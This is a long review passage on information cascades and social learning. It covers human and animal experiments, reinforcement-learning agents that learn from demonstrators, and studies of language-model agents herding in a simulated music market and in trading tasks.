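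A bias that hurts the person who has it can still help the group. A diner who insists on going to the Bell during a cascade at the Anchor is probably making a mistake, but also reveals a tip that the cascade would have hidden. If people in real queues are this stubborn, wrong cascades should be easier to break than the model predicts.

People do much worse when they have to notice that several choices depend on the same evidence. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which people chose in groups of four, after seeing the choices of earlier groups. Each member of the second group has already taken the first group's choices into account, so someone in the third group who adds up all eight choices counts the first group's evidence several times. To correct for this, they may have to count some of the earliest choices *against* the option those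 choices favour. People rarely did this, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else. This fits with the meta-study if people give each choice too little weight but also fail to notice when choices share a source.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret because researchers rarely know what private information each person had. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own evidence. They also cite a study of patients who refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. The kidney queue resembles an example from the 1992 paper, in which a manuscript is submitted to one journal after another. In both cases, the first acceptance ends the process, so anyone deciding later who knows the history sees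 only rejections, and a cascade can form only toward rejection.

Agranov and colleagues' experiment challenges the view that imitation harms groups. They recruited 606 people to play ten games of 20 rounds each. At the start of each game, the computer picked an urn with either six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. In every round, each player guessed the majority colour and then saw a ball drawn at random, which matched the majority colour 60% of the time. In one condition, players in groups of eight saw everyone's draws. In another, they also saw everyone's past guesses.

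The guesses added no evidence about the urn, because players could already see every draw the guesses were based on. A perfect reasoner would have ignored them. But when players saw others' guesses, the share of correct guesses was on average 5% larger, and players agreed with one another more. When the totals of red and green were close, players picked the leading colour 79% of the time if they saw others' guesses and 73% of the time if they did not. When one colour was well ahead, they paid little attention to others' guesses.

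The likely explanation is that people make mistakes even when they have all the evidence. If most of the group reads the tally correctly, an unsure player can check their own reading against the others' guesses. The cascade model leaves out this benefit because its agents never make mistakes.

The comparison has limits. The condition without guesses had only 82 players in three sessions, all online, while half the sessions with guesses took place in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between the online and laboratory sessions with guesses. Everyone also saw new evidence in every round, so a permanent cascade was unlikely to form. An earlier experiment with pairs of players found no significant benefit from seeing a partner's guesses.

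Agranov and colleagues also ran conditions closer to the diners' problem, in which players saw their own draws but not others'. Players who could also see others' guesses did significantly better than those who could not. The researchers calculated that in a group of eight, a perfect reasoner would be right in the last round 81% of the time if it saw only its own draws, 90% if it also saw the others' guesses, and more than 99% if it saw everyone's draws. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four when players saw others' guesses but not their draws, but did better when players saw both. This fits earlier theoretical work showing that when agents see only each other's choices, adding more agents can speed up learning only to a limited extent.

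### What is known about animals

The biologists Giraldeau, Valone and Templeton (2002), in *Potential disadvantages of using socially acquired information*, also described hypothetical scenarios in which watching others brings an animal no benefit or harms it. The risk of harm depends on whether the animal will act against what it already knows, since an animal that always trusts its own experience cannot join a cascade.

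Rieucau and Giraldeau (2009), in *Persuasive companions can be wrong*, tested whether stronger social information was more persuasive to nutmeg mannikins, small birds that feed in flocks. They reported that the birds used misleading information. Mannikins seem to combine what they know with what they see others do, so the behavior of enough companions could in principle outweigh a bird's own correct experience.

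Other animals copy less readily. In *Goats favour personal over social information in an experimental foraging task*, goats relied more on their own information than on a demonstrator's choice when the two conflicted. In van Bergen and colleagues' study, sticklebacks ignored demonstrators when their own experience was reliable. In *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, guppies watched a demonstrator on a screen solve a colour task correctly or incorrectly. Those from control lines relied on the demonstrator as they learned, but those from lines that experimenters had selected for three generations for surviving predators put their own information first.

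The mannikin, goat, stickleback and guppy experiments show when an individual animal might join a cascade, but they do not show that cascades occur. To show that, an experimenter would have to test animals in sequence, know each one's personal information, and find that the later ones copied earlier choices whatever their own information was.

House-hunting ants are a closer example of a whole group going wrong. Ants that follow a pheromone trail to a possible nest site can strengthen the trail, and its pull grows faster than its strength, so scouts become less and less likely to find other sites. If the first few discoveries happen to favour a mediocre site, the whole colony may move there. But this can happen without any ant ignoring its own evidence, because most may never have visited the better site.

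## How reinforcement-learning agents come to learn from others

Unlike the diners and the treasure hunters, an agent trained by reinforcement learning starts without a rule for using other agents' choices. At first, another agent is just a moving part of its input, with nothing to mark that agent as more useful than a wall. Training makes the learner respond to others only if doing so brings more reward. If it first learns to earn that reward alone, it may have little left to gain from watching them.

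Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is hard. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key, go through a door and reach a goal, and earns nothing until it gets there. An expert in the same world opens the door in front of it. A common training method changes the agent's policy π in the direction

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Rₜ,

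where sₜ is what the agent observes at time t, aₜ is its action and Rₜ is the reward that follows. Each term makes an action more likely if reward came after it. But if the observer did not reach the goal itself in that episode, every Rₜ is zero, and so is the sum. The observer has seen exactly what it needed to see, and its policy does not change. Methods that estimate the value of each situation have a similar problem. Without any reward, all the estimates sink towards zero, including the estimate for an open door.

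An observer that sees the complete state of the world may also have nothing to learn from others. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) proves this for an observer that keeps a separate value for every state and earns rewards that do not depend on what the demonstrator does. The state alone then determines the best action, so the demonstrator's behaviour adds no useful information. Watching can help only if the observer cannot see something that matters, or if its network has to treat many states alike.

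### Following a demonstrator that knows the goal

In an early experiment, described in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) put two agents, a demonstrator and an observer, in a simulated pair of rooms. In each episode, the goal was in a random one of the eight corners, hidden from the observer. The demonstrator always knew where it was and went straight there. The observer earned reward only when it reached the goal, and the demonstrator neither helped nor obstructed it.

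When the observer could see the goal, the demonstrator's presence made no difference to how well it learned. When the goal was hidden, the observer learned to reach it in fewer steps with the demonstrator present than alone. An agent that checks eight corners one by one has to visit 4.5 of them on average to find the goal. If it sees which room the demonstrator enters, it has four corners left and needs 2.5 visits, and if it follows the demonstrator all the way, it needs one. A standard learning algorithm was enough because the observer could also find the goal by searching, so it earned some reward from the beginning and could discover that reward came sooner near the demonstrator.

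Borsa and colleagues then restricted the observer's view to its immediate surroundings, so it had to keep the demonstrator in sight. In the larger layouts, observers with a demonstrator did as well as or slightly better than lone agents that could see the goal when it was nearby. The observers looked for the demonstrator, approached it and followed it. They could do this in a nine-room layout they had never seen, which suggests they had learned something more general than a route.

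But they had learned little else. Without the demonstrator, an observer went to the goal if it could see it and otherwise stayed in its starting room. Borsa and colleagues fixed this by hiding the demonstrator during training with a probability that rose from 25% to 100% in four steps. By the end, the observer could find the goal alone.

### Experts without inside information

Borsa's demonstrator had information that the observer lacked. Ndousse and colleagues wanted to know whether an observer could learn from experts that had more skill but no extra information. Their environment, *Goal Cycle*, is a grid of 13 by 13 squares with obstacles and three identical goal tiles, all in new places each episode. An agent has to keep visiting the tiles in a hidden order. The first tile it visits always earns 1 point. After that, the right tile earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.5.

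The penalty makes guessing unprofitable. After the first tile, an agent that picks one of the other two at random is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1.5, so it loses 0.25 per tile on average. An agent that hasn't learned to use its mistakes therefore does best to visit one tile and stop. A skilled agent needs to make at most one mistake per episode, because there are only two possible orders. Ndousse and colleagues produced skilled agents by training them with a small penalty at first and then raising it.

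Each observer shared the grid with two experts. The experts gained nothing by teaching, and the observer got no reward for the copying itself. The observer could see the experts move when they were in view, but had no access to their inputs, actions or rewards. As a substitute for the rewards, the designers deliberately made each agent's colour shift from red towards blue as it earned points and return to red after a penalty. Ndousse and colleagues call this a prestige cue, and it is public information in the ecologists' sense.

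Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents did not benefit from the experts. In every run, they ended up visiting one tile and stopping, as agents trained alone did. Ndousse and colleagues then gave the network a second task, which was to predict its next observation from its current observation and action. Training reduced the average error

J = (1/T) Σₜ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|,

where ŝₜ₊₁ is the prediction. When an expert does something the network did not expect, the error is large, so the demonstration changes the network even if the observer earns nothing. Predicting well also requires the network to anticipate the experts' movements, because the experts are part of what it will see next. The policy uses the same internal layers as the prediction, so it can draw on whatever those layers have come to represent. Nothing in the prediction task rewards copying, however, and an observer that earns less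 by following an expert can learn to stop.

With the added prediction task, some observers reached or passed the experts' level and others learned nothing. Agents trained alone with the same task still stopped after one tile, so prediction was not enough without experts to watch. Reconstructing the current observation instead of predicting the next one also helped, but less. Ndousse and colleagues write that most observers with the prediction task outscored the experts. The exact number is uncertain because the count of four runs in five appears in a caption that attributes it to the reconstruction task.

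Observers outscored experts by letting the experts make the mistakes. At the start of an episode, they waited while an expert tried out the tiles, then followed it once it had found the correct order. Like the copiers in Rogers' model, they avoided the losses that come with learning for oneself, and they took nothing from the agents that did the learning.

Two variations of the experiment show when learning from experts helps. When the experts were less skilled, observers still did better than agents trained alone, but only one run in five outscored the experts. When there was no penalty for a wrong tile, observers learned to find the order themselves instead of relying on the experts. Without the penalty, a random guess gains half a point on average, so there is much less reason to wait for someone else to guess.

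### New environments and missing experts

Ndousse and colleagues also tested the trained agents in three new environments without further training. One had four goal tiles, which can be visited in six orders instead of two, and the others were a set of four rooms and a maze, each with a single goal behind walls. All three contained new experts that had trained there. The observers did better than agents trained alone or by *imitation learning*, which fits a policy directly to records of an expert's observations and actions. The imitators did even worse than the three-tile experts they had copied, which themselves kept taking penalties in the four-tile environment.

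The observers had learned to follow agents that could solve mazes, not to solve mazes themselves, so their advantage depended on having such agents to follow. They could at least tell skilled agents from bad ones, since they still outperformed the alternatives when Ndousse and colleagues added two randomly moving agents to the maze.

An observer trained with experts could become helpless without them. Ndousse and colleagues followed one run in which the observer at first explored for itself and did well when tested alone. After about 500,000 episodes, its score with experts was still rising, but its score alone was falling because it no longer explored unless it had an expert to follow. Not exploring is a sensible way to avoid penalties, but it earns very little. The researchers took the agent from around this point and trained it with experts in only a quarter of the episodes. It kept its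 ability to perform well alone and to use experts, and did better alone than agents that had always trained alone. However, those agents were easy to beat because they never got past the first tile, and the learning curves come from a single run.

### Remembering a demonstration

An animal that watches others feed often has to act on what it saw after they have gone. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents to do the equivalent. They turned Goal Cycle into a three-dimensional world with coloured spheres, bumpy ground and obstacles. The positions and the rewarded order change every episode. The reverse of the rewarded order also counts as correct, so a random guess among n spheres is right with probability

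2 / (n − 1)!,

which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. A correct sphere earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The demonstrator is a scripted bot that knows the order, so this experiment gives it back the inside information that Ndousse's experts lacked.

Bhoopchand and colleagues trained the agents with several additions to ordinary reinforcement learning and removed them in turn, running each version ten times. The table combines their results with details from the work's 2022 preprint.

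| Ingredient | How it works | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | A bot visits the spheres in a correct order | The agent avoids the spheres |
| Memory | The network carries information forward through the episode | The agent scores zero |
| Attention loss | During training, the network has to predict where the other player is | The agent scores zero, even with the bot present |
| Dropout | The bot disappears and reappears at random | The agent follows the bot but cannot continue alone |
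| Growing variety of tasks | Worlds become larger and harder as the agent improves | The agent hardly learns if it starts with the hardest worlds |

The *attention loss* is a penalty for mispredicting the other player's position. It has the same purpose as Ndousse's prediction task but relies on more information from the designers. Ndousse's network had to predict everything it would see next, without labels showing which parts of the scene were agents. In Bhoopchand's version, the designers supply the other player's true position during training, although the finished agent does not need it.

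To measure how much an agent gains from a demonstrator, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare its scores in three versions of the same task. The demonstrator is there throughout (A_full), for the first half (A_half) or not at all (A_solo). If E is the demonstrator's own score, *cultural transmission* is

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

An agent that ignores the demonstrator gets 0, however good it is at the task. An agent that follows perfectly but can't do the task alone gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. An agent that follows perfectly and continues perfectly after the demonstrator leaves gets 1. Intermediate scores are ambiguous, because an agent that follows and remembers imperfectly, earning three-quarters of the demonstrator's score whether the demonstrator stays or leaves, also gets 0.75.

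In a small, flat world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow and then towards 1 as it learned to remember. The measure then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to test different orders of the spheres for itself, and it ran the course more efficiently than the bot, which wasted time going through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough. Agents that had never had a demonstrator did not learn to experiment like this. Ndousse's observer, by contrast, had moved from exploring to relying on experts. Dropout may explain the difference, since it regularly left Bhoopchand's agent to manage alone, but the two experiments differ in many other respects.

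The growing variety of tasks kept the agent dependent on the demonstrator. The program widened the range of worlds whenever cultural transmission during training rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when transmission fell below 0.75. An agent trained this way could use demonstrations in worlds it had never seen, including recorded routes of a human player. On flat worlds with four spheres, it reached a transmission score of 0.85, according to the preprint. It could also continue a demonstrated route for several times the length of the demonstration.

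Bhoopchand and colleagues used a test from animal research to check that the agent was using the demonstration and was not just encouraged by company. Each task had two equally good solutions, the order and its reverse, and the bot showed only one. In 1,000 trials, every complete correct cycle the agent made went in the direction the bot had shown.

The researchers then had the bot demonstrate a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept repeating the wrong route after the bot had left. Like the pure copiers in the evolutionary models, the agent copied without checking. It had met only near-perfect demonstrators during training, so it had never had a reason to check whether they were right.

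It is also unclear whether the agent remembers a path across the ground or the order of the coloured spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the demonstrator leaves, which would distinguish these possibilities much as swapping the landmarks did in the stickleback tank.

### A larger world

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tried the method with the prediction task in a more demanding setting. Their environment, Multi-Agent Craftax, is a simpler game similar to Minecraft, in which agents gather materials, make tools, fight off monsters and earn a point for each of 22 achievements. Some achievements depend on others, as when an agent needs a table before it can make a pickaxe. They trained experts and then trained new agents beside them as observers. In one condition the observers could see the experts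 throughout, in another only for the first 50 steps, and in a third not at all. The experts stayed in the world even when invisible, so every observer could use the tools they left.

| Observer's view of the experts | Average achievements, ordinary agent | Average achievements, agent with the added task |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| First 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Never | 15.44 | Not separately reported |

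Cultural transmission was −0.056 for ordinary agents and −0.010 for agents with the added task, both indistinguishable from zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not produce useful social learning in this world.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements, and agents that never saw them averaged 15.44. An observer that copied the experts perfectly and remembered everything would therefore have scored only

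(15.84 − 15.44) / 15.84 ≈ 0.025,

while the reported uncertainty was about 0.08. The experts had learned by the same basic method as the observers and knew little that the observers could not discover alone. Observers can outscore experts, as Ndousse's did, but short of that this test could hardly have detected social learning. A fairer one would use experts that reach achievements the observers cannot. Ye and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that the agents were often out of one another's sight.

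Their agents did benefit from one another, by using tables that others had built. When four agents learned together without experts, another agent had built the table in more than 90% of uses, compared with about 75% if they had picked tables at random. Building a second table earns no points, so an agent does better to look for an existing one. An agent can use a neighbour's table without learning anything from how the neighbour behaves, though this looks like cooperation on a graph of achievements.

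### What agents do when they can see payoffs

In the experiments so far, the hard part was discovering that another agent mattered at all. Ha and Jeong (2022), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, skipped much of this problem and asked which copying rule training would find. Each of 100 agents holds a string of 15 zeros and ones, and each of the 32,768 possible strings has a payoff. Changing one digit affects the contribution of several others, so small improvements often lead to a string that no single change can improve, even though better strings exist. In every round, an agent sees the strings of three random neighbours with their payoffs, how those payoffs rank and how common each string is, but it isn't told what each number means. A network then produces the agent's next string, and training adjusts the network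 to raise each agent's average payoff.

The network began with random strings. After about 1,500 rounds of training, it copied the most common string among the agent's neighbours, and after about 2,500 it copied the one with the highest payoff. From about 3,000, it copied the best neighbour only if that neighbour's payoff was higher than the agent's own, and otherwise searched at random, which is close to a rule that theorists had already proposed. The final version averaged 83.0 on a scale where the best possible string scores 100, compared with 77.5 for the best of 12 ready-made rules.

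The stages partly reflect the information that Ha and Jeong gave the agents. Learning took longer without the frequencies and much longer without the payoff ranks. The agents received the payoffs as input, so they did not have to infer success from lunges or colours. The experiment therefore shows how training can produce a good rule for using public information when that information is supplied to the agents.

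Ha and Jeong describe the last stage as long-term cooperation, because a random search rarely helps the searcher but occasionally gives everyone a better string to copy. That may be right, but all 100 agents always used the same network, so the population never included freeloaders that copy but never search. Such agents spread in Rogers' model, and the experiment cannot show whether the rule would persist if they appeared.

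They got this result by giving each agent its own payoff. Training went poorly when each agent received the group's average payoff instead. Ye and colleagues also found that a shared reward lowered achievements in their world, probably because it made it harder to tell whose actions had earned the points.

A 2025 preprint, *Social Information Quality Determines Learned Collective Foraging Strategies*, varies what agents can observe about one another. The agents learn to track a moving resource and can explore at random, track it themselves at a cost, or move towards others. Agents that could see only others' locations or actions learned to stay together and track the resource as a group, which worked while the resource was stable but failed as it became more volatile. Agents with richer information, up to and including others' payoffs, copied selectively and otherwise explored or tracked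 the resource on their own, depending on the conditions.

The result fits the difference between observing others' choices and observing their outcomes. A group that has lost the resource can look much like a group that is on it, so an agent that sees only positions has little reason to leave. Seeing a neighbour's payoff fall would give it a reason. Ahmad and Yu's foragers had a similar problem when they relied on crowd size.

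### What this implies about animals

These experiments are good evidence that learning from others can develop without a built-in rule to copy. Borsa's observer earned reward only for reaching the goal, but still learned to find and follow a demonstrator. This bears on the dispute about sticklebacks and bumblebees because it shows that a general learning process can produce behaviour that looks specialised, though it does not show that the fish or the bees acquired theirs this way. Bhoopchand and colleagues say explicitly that they are not presenting their method as a model of how people develop the ability.

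The added training tasks complicate the case for general learning, because without them the observers in Goal Cycle and its three-dimensional successor learned nothing from the experts. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare their attention loss to the tendency of human infants and many animals to look at things that move like living creatures. If the comparison holds, the results favour the associative account of Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, which includes inherited predispositions. They also suggest that such a predisposition would matter most when agents struggle to find reward by searching. Borsa's agents could find it that way without added tasks, whereas the other agents faced heavy penalties for mistakes or had to follow an order that was hard to find by chance.

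The penalty experiment supports another claim about nature, that animals should rely more on others when learning alone is dangerous or takes a lot of time or energy. Field biologists can rarely change how harmful a mistake is while keeping everything else the same. Ndousse and colleagues did this with artificial agents, and reliance on experts disappeared at the lower penalty. But they compared only two penalties in one small grid, which is enough to confirm the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size in animals.

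The experiments are much weaker evidence about how copying spreads through a population. Except for Ha and Jeong's agents and the collective foragers, the observers learned from demonstrators that were already competent and earned rewards in the same way as the observers. Rogers' paradox cannot arise with such demonstrators, because an expert that keeps solving the task for itself, or a bot that knows the answer, stays worth copying however many observers there are.

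For the same reason, they reveal little about how an animal decides whom to copy. Ndousse's observers could ignore agents that moved at random, but a stickleback can seldom dismiss its neighbours so easily. Bhoopchand and colleagues expect that training with experts that are unreliable or have other goals would teach an agent to choose its demonstrators and to know when to explore instead. The agent that kept repeating a wrong route would be a good first candidate for such training.

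## What language-model agents do when they see others' choices

A language-model agent can read about other agents' choices as text, so it can respond to them without first learning to do so in a shared world. Researchers disagree about whether language-model agents give others' choices too much weight. In the largest experiment so far, populations of language models herded far more than people did, but in a replication of a trading experiment they herded less than people.

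### A music market with 168,480 agents

The larger experiment builds on Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. They offered people 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Participants in one market could not see one another's choices, while those in eight others could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. When download counts were visible, a few songs received a larger share of the downloads and the most popular songs varied more from market to market, especially when the page listed songs in order of popularity.

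Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted this design for 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, which the models were unlikely to know from training, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and said whether it would recommend each song. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

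Each model supplied the agents for 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the counts beside song titles listed in random order. In another eight of the same size, they saw the counts with the songs listed from most to least recommended. The total was 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all models. The counts are totals of observed choices and include no information about the outcomes of those choices.

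Hashemi and colleagues mainly used two measures. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares each song's share of the recommendations in an influenced world, p(i), with its share in the independent world, p_ind(i):

D = Σ p(i) log(p(i) / p_ind(i)).

*Unpredictability* is the average difference in a song's share between two influenced worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. It is zero if each song has the same share in every influenced world, and it grows as the shares differ more.

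Suppose there were only two songs, and each got half the recommendations in the independent world. If the first song got 90% in all eight influenced worlds, the divergence would be 0.37 but the unpredictability would be zero, because every influenced world would have the same result. If each song got 90% in four of the worlds, the divergence would still be 0.37, but the unpredictability would be 0.46. In that case, chance differences in the early choices probably decided which song won in each world.

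In all 13 models, seeing the counts moved recommendations away from the independent shares. Mean divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw only the counts, and about four times when the list was also ranked. The ratio is smaller with ranking because ranking increased people's divergence by a larger factor than the models'. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with counts alone and 3.2 times as far with ranking. In the ranked worlds, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Models with higher scores on a general capability index also diverged less, but the reasoning models mostly had the higher scores, and 13 models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability.

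The gap between models and people is much smaller for unpredictability. Reasoning models averaged modestly above the human figure, and non-reasoning models averaged more than twice it. Three reasoning models were slightly below people in the ranked worlds.

Part of the ninefold figure may arise because divergence, unlike unpredictability, magnifies gains from small starting shares. A song that rises from 2% to 20% adds 0.46 to the divergence, but one that rises from 0.1% to 20% adds 1.06. Even without counts, the models' recommendations were more concentrated than people's downloads, so more songs probably started with almost no share.

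Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether a song's share in the independent world or its share among the first 30 agents better predicted its popularity.

| Correlation of a song's popularity with | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent share (counts only) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Share among the first 30 (counts only) | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Independent share (ranked list) | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
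| Share among the first 30 (ranked list) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

When shown only counts, people followed the songs' independent appeal more closely than the choices of the first 30 participants, whereas 12 of the 13 models did the reverse. In Gemma 3 4B's ranked worlds, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while independent appeal hardly predicted popularity (0.118).

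People also recovered from bad starts. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Among language models, the later half was sometimes closer and sometimes further away, and the average change in the ranked worlds was about zero.

Hashemi and colleagues call these persistent departures "runaway cascades". They may not be information cascades in the strict sense, in which choices stop depending on private evidence. Popularity still correlated with independent appeal in every model, although early choices could account for some of that correlation. The models might also correct themselves over a longer run.

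List position probably doesn't explain the herding. In the independent worlds, most models chose titles almost evenly from all 48 positions, whereas people strongly preferred the top of the list. The models also diverged when the titles were in random order.

The comparison with people is only approximate. The human participants heard music, sampled as many songs as they liked and downloaded some, while the agents read lyrics, always sampled four songs and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and want a human replication with the same materials. Each agent population consisted of copies of one model, and no agent received a reward for accuracy.

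The task also had no correct answer. A song's independent appeal is only how often the same model recommends it without seeing counts. An agent might reasonably take popularity as a sign that others will like a song, so a large divergence is evidence of influence but not necessarily of bad recommendations.

### Traders that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a task that Cipriani and Guarino had given to 32 financial professionals in 2009. In the basic version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader's private evidence is a colour, either white, which means the high value is 70% likely, or blue, which means the low value is 70% likely. Traders see earlier trades and a price that a simulated market maker adjusts after each trade. They then say whether they would buy, sell or do nothing if their colour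 were white and if it were blue.

The four models followed their private evidence in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They made the same trade regardless of their evidence in 0–9% of decisions, compared with roughly 20% for the professionals.

These figures exaggerate the difference in herding. Hansen and Lee (2026) later presented a breakdown under the same title. In the basic version, the professionals ignored their evidence and traded in 19% of decisions, but they followed the majority in only about 5% of decisions and went against it in about 9%. In the other version, they followed the majority in about 6%. The models never ignored their evidence to follow the majority in either version, so the difference in herding is about five or six percentage points.

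In the basic version, traders always do best by following their private evidence, because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed. In the other version, the asset's value may not have changed. Traders with private evidence know that it has, but the market maker does not, so the price moves too slowly and a trader can sometimes profit by joining the crowd, or herding. Herding was the most profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never chose it.

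The models' explanations suggest why. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and abstained once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that if its colour was blue, the asset was worth 30, and it chose to sell. That figure is based only on the 70% accuracy of its own evidence. Counting the earlier trades as well gives a value of 83, so it should have bought.

The models therefore avoided herding by neglecting useful evidence in other traders' choices. When Hansen and Lee guided them towards optimal decisions, they herded profitably in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff in this version rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Their rationality also depended on superficial details. They followed their evidence 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad, but only 51% of the time when the colours were swapped.

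In Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), *LLM Trading*, language models traded an asset whose value they could calculate. The asset paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period while cash earned 5% interest, so it was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. Twenty copies of one model traded it for 30 periods. Prices in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o markets typically stayed within one unit of 14. GPT-3.5's prices were typically off by about 5, and the average price in human markets was typically off by about 21. GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced bubbles, as did one of three markets that mixed six models.

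This is evidence that some models can price an asset sensibly, but it is weak evidence about social learning, because the traders could work out the value without one another's choices. Later work also gives less reason for confidence in the pricing. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders show pronounced behavioural patterns familiar from research on human investors.

### Why the results differ

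The models' ages do not easily explain the conflict. Hansen and Lee's trading models are older than several in the song experiment, where the more capable models herded less. If age were the main factor, the trading models should have herded more.

The quality of the private evidence is a better explanation. A trader knows that its evidence is 70% accurate, whereas a song agent has to pick four titles before it reads any lyrics. A title such as "Velvet Web" reveals little about the song, so the count may be the most useful information the agent has. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents preview 12 songs instead of four, both divergence and unpredictability fell.

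Hussain and Nielbo (2026) provide separate evidence for this explanation in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone and then again after reading that four peers agreed on a different, wrong answer. The models abandoned a correct answer for the peers' answer on 22.8% of questions in a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU), 54.8% in a hard science exam (GPQA) and 71.0% in a test of factual recall (SimpleQA). Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the models conformed less on subjects where they were more accurate (correlation −0.92). Model size made no detectable difference across the range from 2.4 to 70 billion active parameters. The models conformed most where they were least able to check an answer, and choosing a song by its title is an extreme case of this.

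The form of the social information probably matters too. A song count gives the total directly, but a trader has to infer what others knew from a sequence of purchases and sales, which the models mostly failed to do. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reworked an earlier experiment that had told each model how many peers chose each answer. When agents instead had to learn others' views from a round-table discussion, herding fell sharply and in some set-ups disappeared. The paper also criticises stated majorities for resembling classic psychology experiments so closely that advanced models recognise them. Such recognition could affect Hansen and Lee's results too, since their instructions mirror those of a published experiment.

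Markets also limit crowd-following, because each purchase raises the price and makes the next purchase less attractive. The song worlds have no such limit, since each recommendation makes the next one more likely and an agent loses nothing by following the crowd. They also ran for 720 turns, compared with eight rounds in the trading sessions, so even a weak pull towards popular songs had time to build up.

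These differences occur together, so the existing results cannot show how much each one contributes. An experimenter could separate them by giving the agents in the song experiment a numerical estimate of each song's quality, or by showing traders a running total of purchases at a fixed price.

The conflict matters for financial stability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that both profitable and mistaken herding add to the risk of extreme losses, so reducing mistaken herding would not remove that risk. Hansen and Lee's guided traders are therefore a concern even though they made better decisions. According to the same paper, no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

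### From one agent to a crowd

An agent that receives many peers' messages may use only a few of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, propose this limited attention as a cause of herding. In their model, each peer j has a score s_j, which combines how much the agent sees of that peer with how central the peer is in the network. The peer's share of the agent's attention is

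s_j^(1/β) / Σₖ s_k^(1/β),

where β is the width of attention. If three peers have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a width of 1 gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the attention. A width of 0.3 gives them about 81%, 15% and 4%, and a width of 3 gives them about 39%, 33% and 29%.

If most agents favour the same peer, narrow attention spreads that peer's evidence through the whole group at the expense of everyone else's. Liu and colleagues measure the loss with the *effective sample size*. If qᵢ is the weight of agent i's initial evidence in the group's final estimate, that estimate is as accurate as a plain average over

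N_eff = 1 / Σ qᵢ²

independent agents. A thousand agents with equal weights count as 1,000. But if nearly everyone's main source is the same agent and attention is narrow enough, the effective size cannot exceed 8, however large the population. It approaches 2 as attention narrows further.

In Liu and colleagues' theory, wide attention gives all agents equal weight only if links are mutual and every agent has the same number of them. If 99 agents are linked only to one central agent, their formula gives an effective size of about 4 even with the widest possible attention.

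These limits apply when agents give almost no weight to their own initial evidence. The language-model agents prompted to keep their initial beliefs gave others a median weight of only about 0.25. At that weight, the limit rises from 2 to about 24 under the same equations, which is still very low for a population of thousands.

Liu and colleagues report that populations of language-model agents moved between herding and accurate pooling as the width of attention changed. But they set that width themselves by choosing which peers' messages each agent received, so their experiments are evidence of what narrow attention would do, and much weaker evidence that it causes herding when agents can read everything. Narrow attention could contribute to herding in the song worlds, where every agent sees the same leading songs, but Hashemi and colleagues did not measure attention.

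Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how an agent responds to its contacts without assuming why it responds that way. They placed 1,000 agents, all running the small model Mistral 7B, in simulated social networks. Some agents began by sharing a political post. The others learned how many of the accounts they followed had shared it and decided whether to share it too.

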